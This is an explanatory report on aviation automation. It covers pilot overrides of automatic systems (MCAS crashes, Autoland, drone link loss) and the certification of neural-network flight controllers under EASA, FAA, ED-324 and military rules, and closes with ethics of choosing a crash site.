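On 29 October 2018, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered the automatic trim more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel it. The aircraft crashed less than 12 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people aboard died. The night before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches and completed their flight. The crew of Flight 610 did not find this effective override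 while dealing with alarms about speed, altitude and a supposed stall.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, which left them a hand-turned wheel for moving the stabiliser. At the aircraft's high speed, air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the electric trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The crew had understood enough to choose the right switches, but the override failed at the last step, the aircraft's response.

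Boeing's safety assessment had depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, while one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. US accident investigators also found that when Boeing tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS commands, it did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause them, so the test pilots faced the trim movement without the many accompanying alarms.

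The original MCAS design also removed the pilots' most instinctive override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that cutout because it was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. The redesigned version compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the condition arises, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column.

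The MCAS crashes are strong evidence about overrides, though not about neural networks, because MCAS was a short, conventional program. Cancelling one command is little use if the system soon repeats it. That is a good reason for a pilot's override to latch, as some run time assurance switches do, until the pilot deliberately gives control back. The crashes also changed how engineers regard assumptions about crews. Neogi and colleagues report that authorities asked two standards committees to deal with these assumptions, but that in 2025 the industry still had no well-established guide to validating predictions of how pilots will respond to a failure. Engineers will need to make more of these predictions for learned controllers, with less history to base them on.

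### When the pilot is the hazard

Giving a person final authority over the AI is dangerous if that person is unconscious or means harm. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later, the Airbus A320 crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The captain had plenty of time to notice the descent, understand it and decide what to do, but he could not get through the cockpit door, which was designed to keep hijackers out.

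EASA's guidance for Level 2 would not have prevented this crash. Under the guidance, some collaborative systems should detect a pilot's poor decisions in time-critical situations, using cues such as stress in the voice, but only so that the AI can alert and assist the pilot. An automatic terrain-avoidance system that the co-pilot could not switch off might have saved the aircraft, but on the 737 MAX the hazard was a system with that much power over the controls.

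These demands conflict only if one rule has to govern every function. A system could reasonably have final authority when independent sensors can reliably measure a hazard, such as a mountain ahead, and a single manoeuvre can avoid it. The pilot should have final authority when choosing the right action requires knowledge the system lacks, as when a crew has to choose between two bad airports. This division depends on a judgement about likely errors, and it will sometimes be wrong. A pilot might have a good reason to fly closer to terrain than a monitor allows, for example to make a forced landing.

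An incapacitated crew is an easier case, because nobody is competing for control. In August 2005, the cabin of Helios Airways Flight 522 failed to pressurise, and the pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot held the Boeing 737 on its programmed route until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died. The autopilot worked as designed, but it could not land the aircraft without a crew.

Garmin Autoland is an emergency landing system for smaller aircraft that uses conventional automation rather than a learned controller. It activates when a person presses a button or when it infers that the pilot cannot fly. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

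Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, reported an incapacitated pilot and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that the pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were never incapacitated. They left the system on because they faced mountains, cloud, icing and an unexplained loss of pressure.

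The system was therefore wrong about the pilots, but its action was still useful because landing soon was sensible either way. The pilots could have overridden it but chose not to. According to the operator, one reason was Autoland's all-or-nothing design, which did not let them keep some of its help while flying the rest themselves. We can infer almost nothing about the system's reliability from one landing, but this one is a good example of a takeover that does little harm when its diagnosis is wrong.

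### Airbus, Boeing and the last word

Airliner makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots or computers should have final authority at the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Modern Airbus aircraft have hard limits. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67°, pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted or raising the nose until the wing stalls. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls resist as the pilot nears the boundary, but the pilot can exceed it by applying more force.

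A hard limit, as in the Airbus design, lets a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back and get the best safe climb without having to judge how far to pull. This saves time by removing a decision from the five steps of an override. A soft limit, as in the Boeing design, lets the pilot exceed the limit if the computer is wrong, or if damaging the aircraft is better than hitting a hillside.

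The 2008 accident near Learmonth shows how a hard limit can keep a pilot from correcting a computer's error in time. False angle-of-attack readings made the A330's computers act as though the aircraft were about to stall, and they pushed the nose down. The captain was right to pull back on his sidestick, but at first nothing seemed to happen. By the time the aircraft responded, the sudden dive had thrown people around the cabin, injuring more than 100.

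Neither Boeing nor Airbus follows its philosophy everywhere. Boeing's MCAS could overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. An Airbus drops its stall protection when its computers lose reliable data, as happened on Air France 447, so the pilot then has more authority but less information. Accident rates cannot show which philosophy is safer, because the two fleets also differ in age, routes, operators and much else. Hard limits still have a clear role for a learned controller. Engineers can impose them on the network without reducing the pilot's authority, and decide separately whether the pilot may exceed them.

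### One pilot awake in cruise

Airlines and manufacturers have considered leaving one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and requires it to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The agency commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace centres. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the study's simulator experiments, which covered normal flights and failures.

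*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) did not support having one pilot fly instead of two. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA said it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

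Pilots' organisations took this as a vindication. The ECA said that the finding "could not be clearer", according to FLYER. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further, arguing that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety. It points to workload, fatigue, incapacitation, security and small problems that a lone pilot may let grow into errors. The study supports the unions on present aircraft, but its failure to demonstrate equal safety there does not rule it out in future cockpits, and the unions also have jobs at stake.

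The medical objection is harder to solve with engineering. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) stress in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that the second pilot is one of the main safeguards if the first becomes unfit to fly. Both pilots work the same schedule on the same night, so their lapses in alertness are not fully independent, but a second pilot still makes it much less likely that nobody is alert.

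Such lapses appear to be common. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 pilots said they had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The true share could be lower, because the ECA published the survey, it covered the busy summer season, and tired pilots may have been more willing to respond. Even half the reported share would be a serious objection to relying on one pilot.

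The sleeping pilot is not a quick backup either. People can be groggy for up to half an hour after waking, but the aircraft in the worked example would reach its limit from cruising height in 11 minutes. An AI that could keep the aircraft safe for that half hour would make the arrangement more plausible, but it would then be the second pilot and engineers would have to certify it as one.

American experience with small jets offers only indirect evidence. In September 2026, the FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations designed for single-pilot use. This suggests that removing a pilot from a cockpit designed for two is riskier than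 designing for one from the start, but it does not measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups had only one. The FAA also found falsified records and improper training among the exemption holders, which may explain part of the difference.

### When the link fails

The operator of an uncrewed aircraft can override it only through a radio link, which adds a delay even when it works. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit takes about 0.24 seconds each way, so the operator sees a picture at least that old, and a command takes as long again to reach the aircraft. The total delay of nearly half a second is tolerable for choosing a new route but bad for correcting for a gust just above the runway.

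If the link fails completely, the aircraft follows a stored plan, such as climbing, flying to a set point, circling to try to regain contact, and then returning to land. People choose this plan in advance, so it may be out of date when the aircraft needs it because traffic or weather has changed.

An aircraft's automatic procedure for returning after it loses its control link can fail to start. In August 2010, an uncrewed US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

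A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after a failed takeover and a mistaken reliance on its lost-link plan, which it follows when it loses contact with the ground. When the pilot's console locked up, he transferred control to a second console without first matching its lever positions to those on the original. A lever that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine, and it was in the position that cuts off the fuel. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to start its lost-link plan and climb. Without engine power it could only glide, and it crashed without injuring anyone.

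Links also limit how much a safety case can rely on the operator. A remote operator who catches every error but is connected only 99% of the time is no better a safeguard than a pilot aboard who catches 99% of errors. The operator may be worse, because mountains, storms and jamming can cut the link just when flying is difficult.

While the link is down, nobody can override the AI, so the aircraft is in effect operating at Level 3B. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For an uncrewed aircraft, that means testing how the learned controller, its monitor and its stored plan work together with the link switched off, including when a failure begins before contact is lost.

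## What must be shown before a learned controller is approved for flight?

Civil authorities approve flight software based largely on documents that trace each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to lines of code, and the code to tests. This tracing fails for a trained network because nobody wrote the part that determines how it flies. European and American regulators have begun to agree on a replacement for less critical functions, but they have no agreed method for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, which include much of flight control.

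### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers assess the aircraft before its software. Following the guideline ARP4761, they list the ways each function could fail and judge the worst effect of each failure. Elevators that stop responding on approach will probably cause a crash, so that failure is catastrophic. It is a minor failure if a display suggests an uneconomic altitude and the crew wastes some fuel. The severity determines how rare the failure must be and the function's development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

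*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) explains that three other documents cover the rest of the work: ARP4754 for the whole system, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware. The table shows how the demands on software grow with the level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must be shown to affect the result |
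| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No demand |
| E | None | 0 | No demand |

Levels A and C differ by only nine objectives, although at level A someone other than the developer has to do much more of the checking. The number of objectives drops much more between levels C and D.

Suppose an autopilot must never bank the aircraft more than 30°. Engineers turn this into a requirement for the autopilot, then into a more detailed one for its software ("limit the commanded bank angle to 30° either way"), and then into a few lines of code. Each step refers back to the one above it, and each requirement has its own tests. An inspector can trace the requirements down to the code to check that the developers left nothing out, or trace the code back up to find any that no requirement calls for.

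The last column of the table serves the same purpose. For example, a rule might sound a warning if the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. These three conditions can combine in eight ways. At level A, testers need to try at least four of the combinations, chosen to show that each condition can change the result by itself. If the tests for all the requirements still don't exercise some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody wanted.

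### Where a trained network breaks the trail

Engineers can still set high-level requirements for a learned autopilot, such as keeping the bank angle below 30°, and test whether it meets them. But they cannot write a detailed requirement for a single weight, because training sets the weights and none of them has a meaning of its own.

Coverage also stops being a useful measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every unit of a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds. A team could write that loop without errors, meet the coverage target with one test and still have a network that crashes the aircraft.

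A network may also behave differently on the flight computer than on the computer that trained it. Flight computers are often less powerful, so engineers may have to store the weights less precisely. Suppose they round weights between −1 and 1 to 256 evenly spaced values. Each weight then changes by up to 0.004. A unit that adds up 256 inputs, each of size 1, could be wrong by as much as 1, though if the rounding errors are random, the typical error is only about 0.04. The difference will usually be harmless, but someone has to show that it is before the controller is approved.

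NASA and the FAA have supported the Overarching Properties, a more flexible alternative to the long lists of objectives. An applicant argues that the intended behaviour is the right one (intent), that the product does what was intended (correctness), and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Luettig and colleagues tried this approach on a system that uses machine learning to recognise the devices plugged into an aircraft's computers, and it helped them find several reasons to doubt their own case. Innocuity looks especially hard to show for a neural network, because engineers can find and delete unneeded parts of ordinary code, but a network's unwanted behaviour comes from the same weights as the rest of its behaviour.

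### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces the missing part of the trail with learning assurance, which is meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform as required on inputs it has not seen. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds another V for the learning, which makes a W. The first V runs from the requirements for the learned part down to training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second runs from that model down to flight software and hardware, then up to tests of the complete system.

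Suppose a company wants a neural network to fly an approach from 300 metres down to 60. A conventional program can calculate the best commands but is too slow to use in flight, so the company trains the network to imitate it.

The company must first define the operational design domain, for example speeds of 120 to 160 knots, crosswinds up to 20 knots, a range of weights and no ice. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft guidance treats this domain as a substitute for traceability. Engineers can't trace a network's command to a rule, but they can check that the network issued it in conditions they had declared and tested.

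The data must then cover the domain. Five variables, each divided into ten bands, give 100,000 combinations, so ten examples of each would make a million. A sixth variable divided the same way, such as gust strength, would raise that to ten million. EASA also expects the company to check that the examples are accurate and correctly labelled. If the slow program gives bad commands in a strong tailwind, the network will learn to give them too. EASA expects the company to keep separate sets of examples for training, tuning and the final test.

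During training, the company records enough for an auditor to trace how each version of the model was produced. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software. A company has to qualify its training tools if it wants them to count as evidence; otherwise, the evidence has to come from the finished model.

Verification of that model includes what EASA calls generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than it did in the test. A standard bound for n independent test examples is

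true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 0.5% guarantees only that the true rate is below 1.7%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million examples. They must also be independent, and a hundred consecutive moments from the same approach are worth little more than one.

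Such a bound does not by itself give a failure rate per flight hour. A controller that sends 50 commands a second sends 180,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% means 180 bad commands every hour. Most would last a fiftieth of a second and have no noticeable effect, but fifty in a row could bring the aircraft down short of the runway. The bound doesn't show whether errors will be isolated or consecutive, so the company needs to test and analyze the whole control loop to find out.

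The company then converts the trained model into flight software and shows that the conversion has not degraded it. EASA ties the evidence to the specific onboard computer, so if the company changes the processor, it has to work out which parts of the evidence to repeat. After the conversion, the company tests the complete system.

Once the aircraft is in service, the operator has to watch for drift. If an airline starts using the system at an airport with a steeper approach, the network may operate near the edge of its domain more often without ever leaving it. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. Engineers may retrain the network, but only on the ground and through a controlled change process.

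Many of these steps still lack proven methods. EASA managed a two-year project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis sought practical ways to show that data are representative and that models are robust and generalise. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the consortium identified and assessed some methods and tools and proposed a development process based on the W. These results do not provide a settled method for every kind of model.

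### The draft standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) has been trying to turn learning assurance into a common standard, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises Draft 7, from August 2025. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but only to models that learn from worked examples (supervised models) and are frozen before use. It excludes anything above level C, as well as human factors and information security.

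The committee groups the models and the data processing they need into a "machine-learning constituent". Existing standards still apply to everything else. This makes the draft easier to adopt, because an aircraft maker doesn't have to change how it develops the rest of the aircraft.

Agreement on ED-324 has come slowly. The first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. It also listed a report on human factors, due the same day, and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. The gaps must be identified before anyone can fill them, so a standard for controllers trained by trial and error is probably years away.

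### A level C part in a level A function

A controller that could crash the aircraft by itself is a level A item, two levels above the draft's limit. But the limit applies to the learned part, and engineers can sometimes lower a part's level by changing the system around it.

ARP4754 permits this when a catastrophe could happen only if two independently developed parts both contained mistakes. Engineers may then develop one part to level A and the other to level B or C, or both parts to level B. The table applies these rules to a learned controller.

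| Design | Lowest level for the network | Within the draft standard's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone moves the elevators | A | No |
| The network and an independent second channel, both at level B | B | No |
| A level A monitor and backup guard the network | C | Yes |
| The network suggests something minor and a pilot decides | D | Yes |

The monitored design that ASTM F3269 describes therefore barely fits, and only if the monitor and backup can handle every catastrophic mistake the network could make. If the network could overstress the wing in a fifth of a second and the monitor needs half a second to respond, the network can cause a catastrophe on its own and goes back to level A. Level C describes how carefully engineers developed the network and doesn't guarantee reliability, so they still need separate evidence of how often the network errs and how often the monitor misses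 those errors.

EASA may not accept the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level simply because a learned component is a subset of a larger system. On a narrow reading, this stops developers from splitting up the learned part and assigning some pieces a lower level. On a broad reading, it would also deny the network any credit for the monitor beside it, which would rule out the only design in the table that puts a network in control of a critical function. A company planning a learned controller would be wise to settle that question with EASA before collecting data.

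A pilot can also lower the level by making the failure less severe. If a crew could easily correct the network's mistake, engineers may be able to classify the failure as major rather than catastrophic. The crew needs enough time to make the correction, so for an error such as an unwanted descent, this argument would work only above a stated height.

Even a level C controller would fall outside the draft if engineers had trained it by reinforcement learning, as they did the controllers used for air combat in the X-62A. Engineers might try to get around this by letting one network learn by trial and error, recording its commands in millions of situations and training a second network to reproduce them. The second network would have learned from worked examples, but nobody would know whether the examples were right. Accepting it on those grounds would defeat the purpose of the draft, even if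 it met the wording.

### Europe's rules and their dates

EASA's concept papers are guidance that the agency can apply to individual certification projects. The binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). Like the draft standard, the proposal initially limits how critical a learned system may be, and it forbids safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation.

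Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, including aircraft certification. Until it takes effect, applicants work from special conditions agreed for each project.

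The EU AI Act affects aircraft indirectly. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that AI used as a safety component of a certified aircraft is likely to count as high-risk. Most of the Act does not apply to such components, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on them. Those requirements include data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

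In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation. Under the original timetable, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products would have applied from 2 August 2027. The amended *Article 113* moves this to 2 August 2028. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, a few days earlier than originally planned.

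The Omnibus also extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the lawmakers describing this as a technical correction that leaves aviation's authorities and procedures in place. The postponement therefore gives others more relief than it gives aircraft makers, whose obligations come from the aviation rule that the Commission eventually adopts. The amendments set no date for adopting that rule.

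### The FAA starts from applications

EASA wrote its framework first, while the FAA has preferred to learn from real applications. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA commits to using existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate. It wants AI to meet strong safety criteria and preferably to improve on what aircraft can do now. It plans to start with low-criticality functions and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, where less is at stake. It also plans to rely on standards written jointly with industry.

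The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which is fixed before flight, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing, and the first approvals will cover only learned AI. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because accountability has to rest with the people who design and develop a system. This is close to Hobbs and Li's objection to calling an AI ethical. The warning fits poorly with EASA's Level 2B, in which a person and an AI "collaborate" towards a shared goal. Engineers could safely use such language as shorthand for how tasks move between pilot and software. But it could do harm if a safety case relied on the AI to behave like a colleague, for instance by reporting high uncertainty, without a requirement and a test for that behaviour.

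The roadmap's approach has produced at least one agreed case. Collins Aerospace developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the function is at level D and that the FAA has approved an issue paper, a document that records how a company may show compliance on a novel point. The network is a small part of a larger system, but it was not treated more leniently for that reason. Collins had to describe the network and its design domain, the data and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability.

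This precedent is narrow. The pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion from the network, and following one burns some extra fuel. Collins also had the original algorithm to compare the network with. Engineers who train a controller by trial and error have no such source of right answers, and their controller acts before anyone can review its commands. The method was also approved before it had any record in airline service, which might reveal problems that the tests did not.

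EASA had also hoped to grant an approval at about the same time. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency's framework would allow one in 2025. When EASA described its work to Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it named no approved airborne system.

At meetings with industry, the FAA has since described what it wants to know about a trained model: how closely its output matches the expected output, how it behaves inside and outside its design domain, how much error to expect on new inputs, how confident one can be in an output, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole domain. An applicant would turn each of these into a numerical requirement. For a learned altitude controller, for example, the requirement might be that a one-metre change in measured altitude moves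 the elevator by no more than 0.5°. Altimeter noise of three metres could then move it by at most 1.5°.

The FAA treats whatever a model does inside its design domain as intended behaviour and whatever it does outside as unintended. A dangerous command in ordinary conditions would then count as part of the model's expected statistical error, although an accident investigator would certainly call it unintended. The limit on sensitivity makes such commands less likely, because a network whose output changes only gradually is less likely to have small regions of inputs between the test points that produce very bad commands.

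How to certify more critical functions also remains unsettled in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, notes uncertainty about how to confidently certify uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

### How the military decides

Civil authorities do not certify military aircraft, which is one reason learned controllers could fly fighters before any standard for them existed. In the United States, each service has its own airworthiness authority. Engineers select the criteria that apply to the aircraft from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and agree with the authority on how to show that the aircraft meets them. The handbook dates from 2014 and was written for conventional flight controls and software, so engineers have to adapt its criteria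 for a neural network.

If the aircraft does not meet a criterion, the next step is to determine how much risk remains and who may accept it. To assess this risk, the system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of a mishap with its probability.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
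| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official.

Suppose a learned controller without safeguards would lose the aircraft once in 1,000 hours, and a test programme lasts 50 hours. The chance of a loss during the programme is about 5%. The standard suggests treating anything between 1% and 10% as "probable", which makes the risk "high". If automatic limits and a safety pilot together catch 999 of every 1,000 such errors, the chance falls to about one in 20,000, which counts as "remote" and lowers the risk to "serious". A less senior official can then approve the flights, although the controller itself is no more reliable.

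The probability means little without its unit. The standard's suggested upper limit for "improbable" is one in a million. Counted over an aircraft's life of 8,000 hours, this is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the civil limit for a catastrophic failure. Counted per flight hour, it is a thousand times looser than the civil limit. The standard also counts any loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, so losing an expensive jet can be catastrophic even with no pilot aboard.

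For software, the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe gets the most demanding treatment, including code analysis, even if independent safeguards have time to step in. The treatment drops by one grade, and no longer includes code analysis, only if something other than the software has to complete each command and redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazard. Adding a monitor that steps in only when needed therefore does not lower the requirements, unlike under the civil rule. Code analysis is also a poor fit for a network, because it would reveal very little about how the network flies.

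Military approval differs from civil approval mainly because a named official can knowingly accept a risk that a civil authority would have to refuse. This is reasonable for a test over an empty range with a crew who understand the danger, but it would be hard to defend for passengers, who can't judge the risk. A controller with a long record of successful military tests must therefore still meet the civil standard.

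### Too strict or too weak?

Industry's main complaint is that manufacturers will have to certify the same network twice if EASA and the FAA ask for different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost would probably keep machine learning, and any safety benefit it brings, out of aircraft altogether. They want the two agencies to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings. Avionics companies have an interest in cheaper approval, but the argument doesn't depend on lower standards, since a single demanding process would also avoid the duplication.

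Another objection is that certification considers only what happens when a system fails, not the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft would change that by letting a special board approve a one-step reduction in the assurance level of a system that clearly makes flying safer. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. For example, a learned system similar to Auto GCAS might save many crews, but a false pull-up could destroy a healthy aircraft, so the system would get no reduction for the failure that is hardest to rule out.

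Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until about 2050. By comparison, uncrewed combat aircraft already choose their own manoeuvres to carry out a pilot's broad orders.

Pilots' unions think the rules are too permissive. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that AI should meet the same standards as any other system. In a joint paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the unions insist that people keep full control in all operations. Applied literally, the demand for identical standards would ban neural networks from any function that needs detailed traceability, because a network contains nothing to trace to. Such a ban is defensible for a network that controls the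 elevators, but much harder to justify for one that suggests a cruising altitude.

The FAA's concern about the draft standard is more technical and, for a learned controller, more serious. It thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. A disciplined process gives good assurance for ordinary software partly because reviewers can read everything it produces, including the code. With a neural network, they can review the data and training records but not the trained network itself, so good records are weaker evidence that the network is correct. Tests of the finished model provide more direct evidence, but for the most critical functions they would require the same impossible number of failure-free hours as any other test.

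Because Draft 7 leaves out human factors, a company could meet all of its objectives for a controller that shares the flying with a pilot before any pilot had tried to take over from the network. Leaving out human factors is a practical way for the committee to finish a first edition, and EASA's guidance covers them separately.

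## Who is responsible for what the AI does, and what counts as ethical use?

Certification determines whether an aircraft may fly, but not whether a particular flight is justified or who should be held responsible if the AI hurts someone. Some researchers want to build ethical rules into the machine, while Hobbs and Li would rather govern how people design and use it.

### Ethics in the machine or in its use

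Hobbs and Li report that Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues argue in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that engineers can and should program AI with a procedure for making ethical decisions. The paper uses the Agent, Deed, Consequence model, in which people judge an action by the actor's character and intentions, the act itself and its results. Each part corresponds to a school of moral philosophy: virtue ethics (character), deontology (rules and duties) and consequentialism (results).

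The three parts of the model can conflict. For example, an operator might fly a drone through closed airspace to deliver urgent medicine. The intention and the result are good, but the act breaks a rule. A program based on the model would need weights to settle such cases, and someone would have to choose them.

The best reason to build ethics into the AI is that it will sometimes have to choose when no person can. If an uncrewed aircraft loses its engine and its radio link, its software will choose where it comes down. If the designers leave ethics out, the software will still choose a place, perhaps the nearest flat one, even if people are standing there.

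Hobbs and Li focus on use partly because societies disagree about ethics. They cite the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which different groups gave different answers about whom a driverless car should spare. They also retell the legend of the golem of Prague, an artificial defender that misinterpreted its instructions, as a warning against believing that people can anticipate every situation. Another reason is that people can explain a decision, learn from it and be punished for it, whereas punishing a network would achieve nothing.

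However, their own advice partly blurs the distinction. They suggest that an algorithm for ethical dilemmas should share its users' ethical boundaries, and that developers should poll those users before wide deployment. This is a way of choosing the machine's rules, and it leaves out the people under the flight path, who never chose to use the aircraft but could be killed by it.

### Where should a damaged aircraft come down?

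Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft worth $5 million loses its engine and radio link, and can glide to any of three places.

| Landing place | Chance of killing someone | Chance of losing the aircraft | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield beyond a suburb | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | None |
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | Damaged crops |
| Reservoir | 1 in 100,000 | Certain | Fuel in a town's drinking water |

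The risk at the airfield is the 1 in 10 chance of falling short multiplied by the 1 in 20 chance that the wreck then kills someone in the suburb.

A controller that only added up expected costs would probably try for the airfield. Compared with the farmland, the airfield saves $4.5 million on average and adds a 1 in 250 chance of a death. The farmland would come out ahead only if the designers valued a life at more than

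$4.5 million ÷ 0.004 ≈ $1.1 billion

US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $14 million in their cost-benefit studies. With that figure, the aircraft would glide over the suburb to the airfield, making a death five times as likely to save property. A rule against putting people at extra risk to save the aircraft would exclude the airfield, but it would not settle the choice between the farmland and the reservoir. The reservoir is a hundred times safer for people on the ground, but a whole town might lose its water. In the Agent, Deed, Consequence model, designers would have to express these considerations as weights. The "agent" part would contribute little, because the aircraft has no motives.

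Designers who followed Hobbs and Li would have to make the same choices before the flight. They could plan a route that never put a suburb between the aircraft and its runway, survey emergency landing sites and store a ranked list that a named person had approved. Ranking the sites would still require a judgement about lives, property and drinking water. Under either approach, someone has to choose the population map. A census map shows where people sleep, so at noon it could make a crowded business district look almost empty.

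The stored list is better for emergencies that designers can foresee, because residents, the water company and the regulator can examine it and object before anyone is in danger. It fails when every listed site is out of reach, or when the aircraft's camera shows a football match on the best one. The aircraft then needs a general rule for choosing a site, so a complete design would probably use both.

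### The Pentagon's five principles

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) adopted five ethical principles for AI. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, includes them in full. The table paraphrases them and adds an example of what each could mean in flight.

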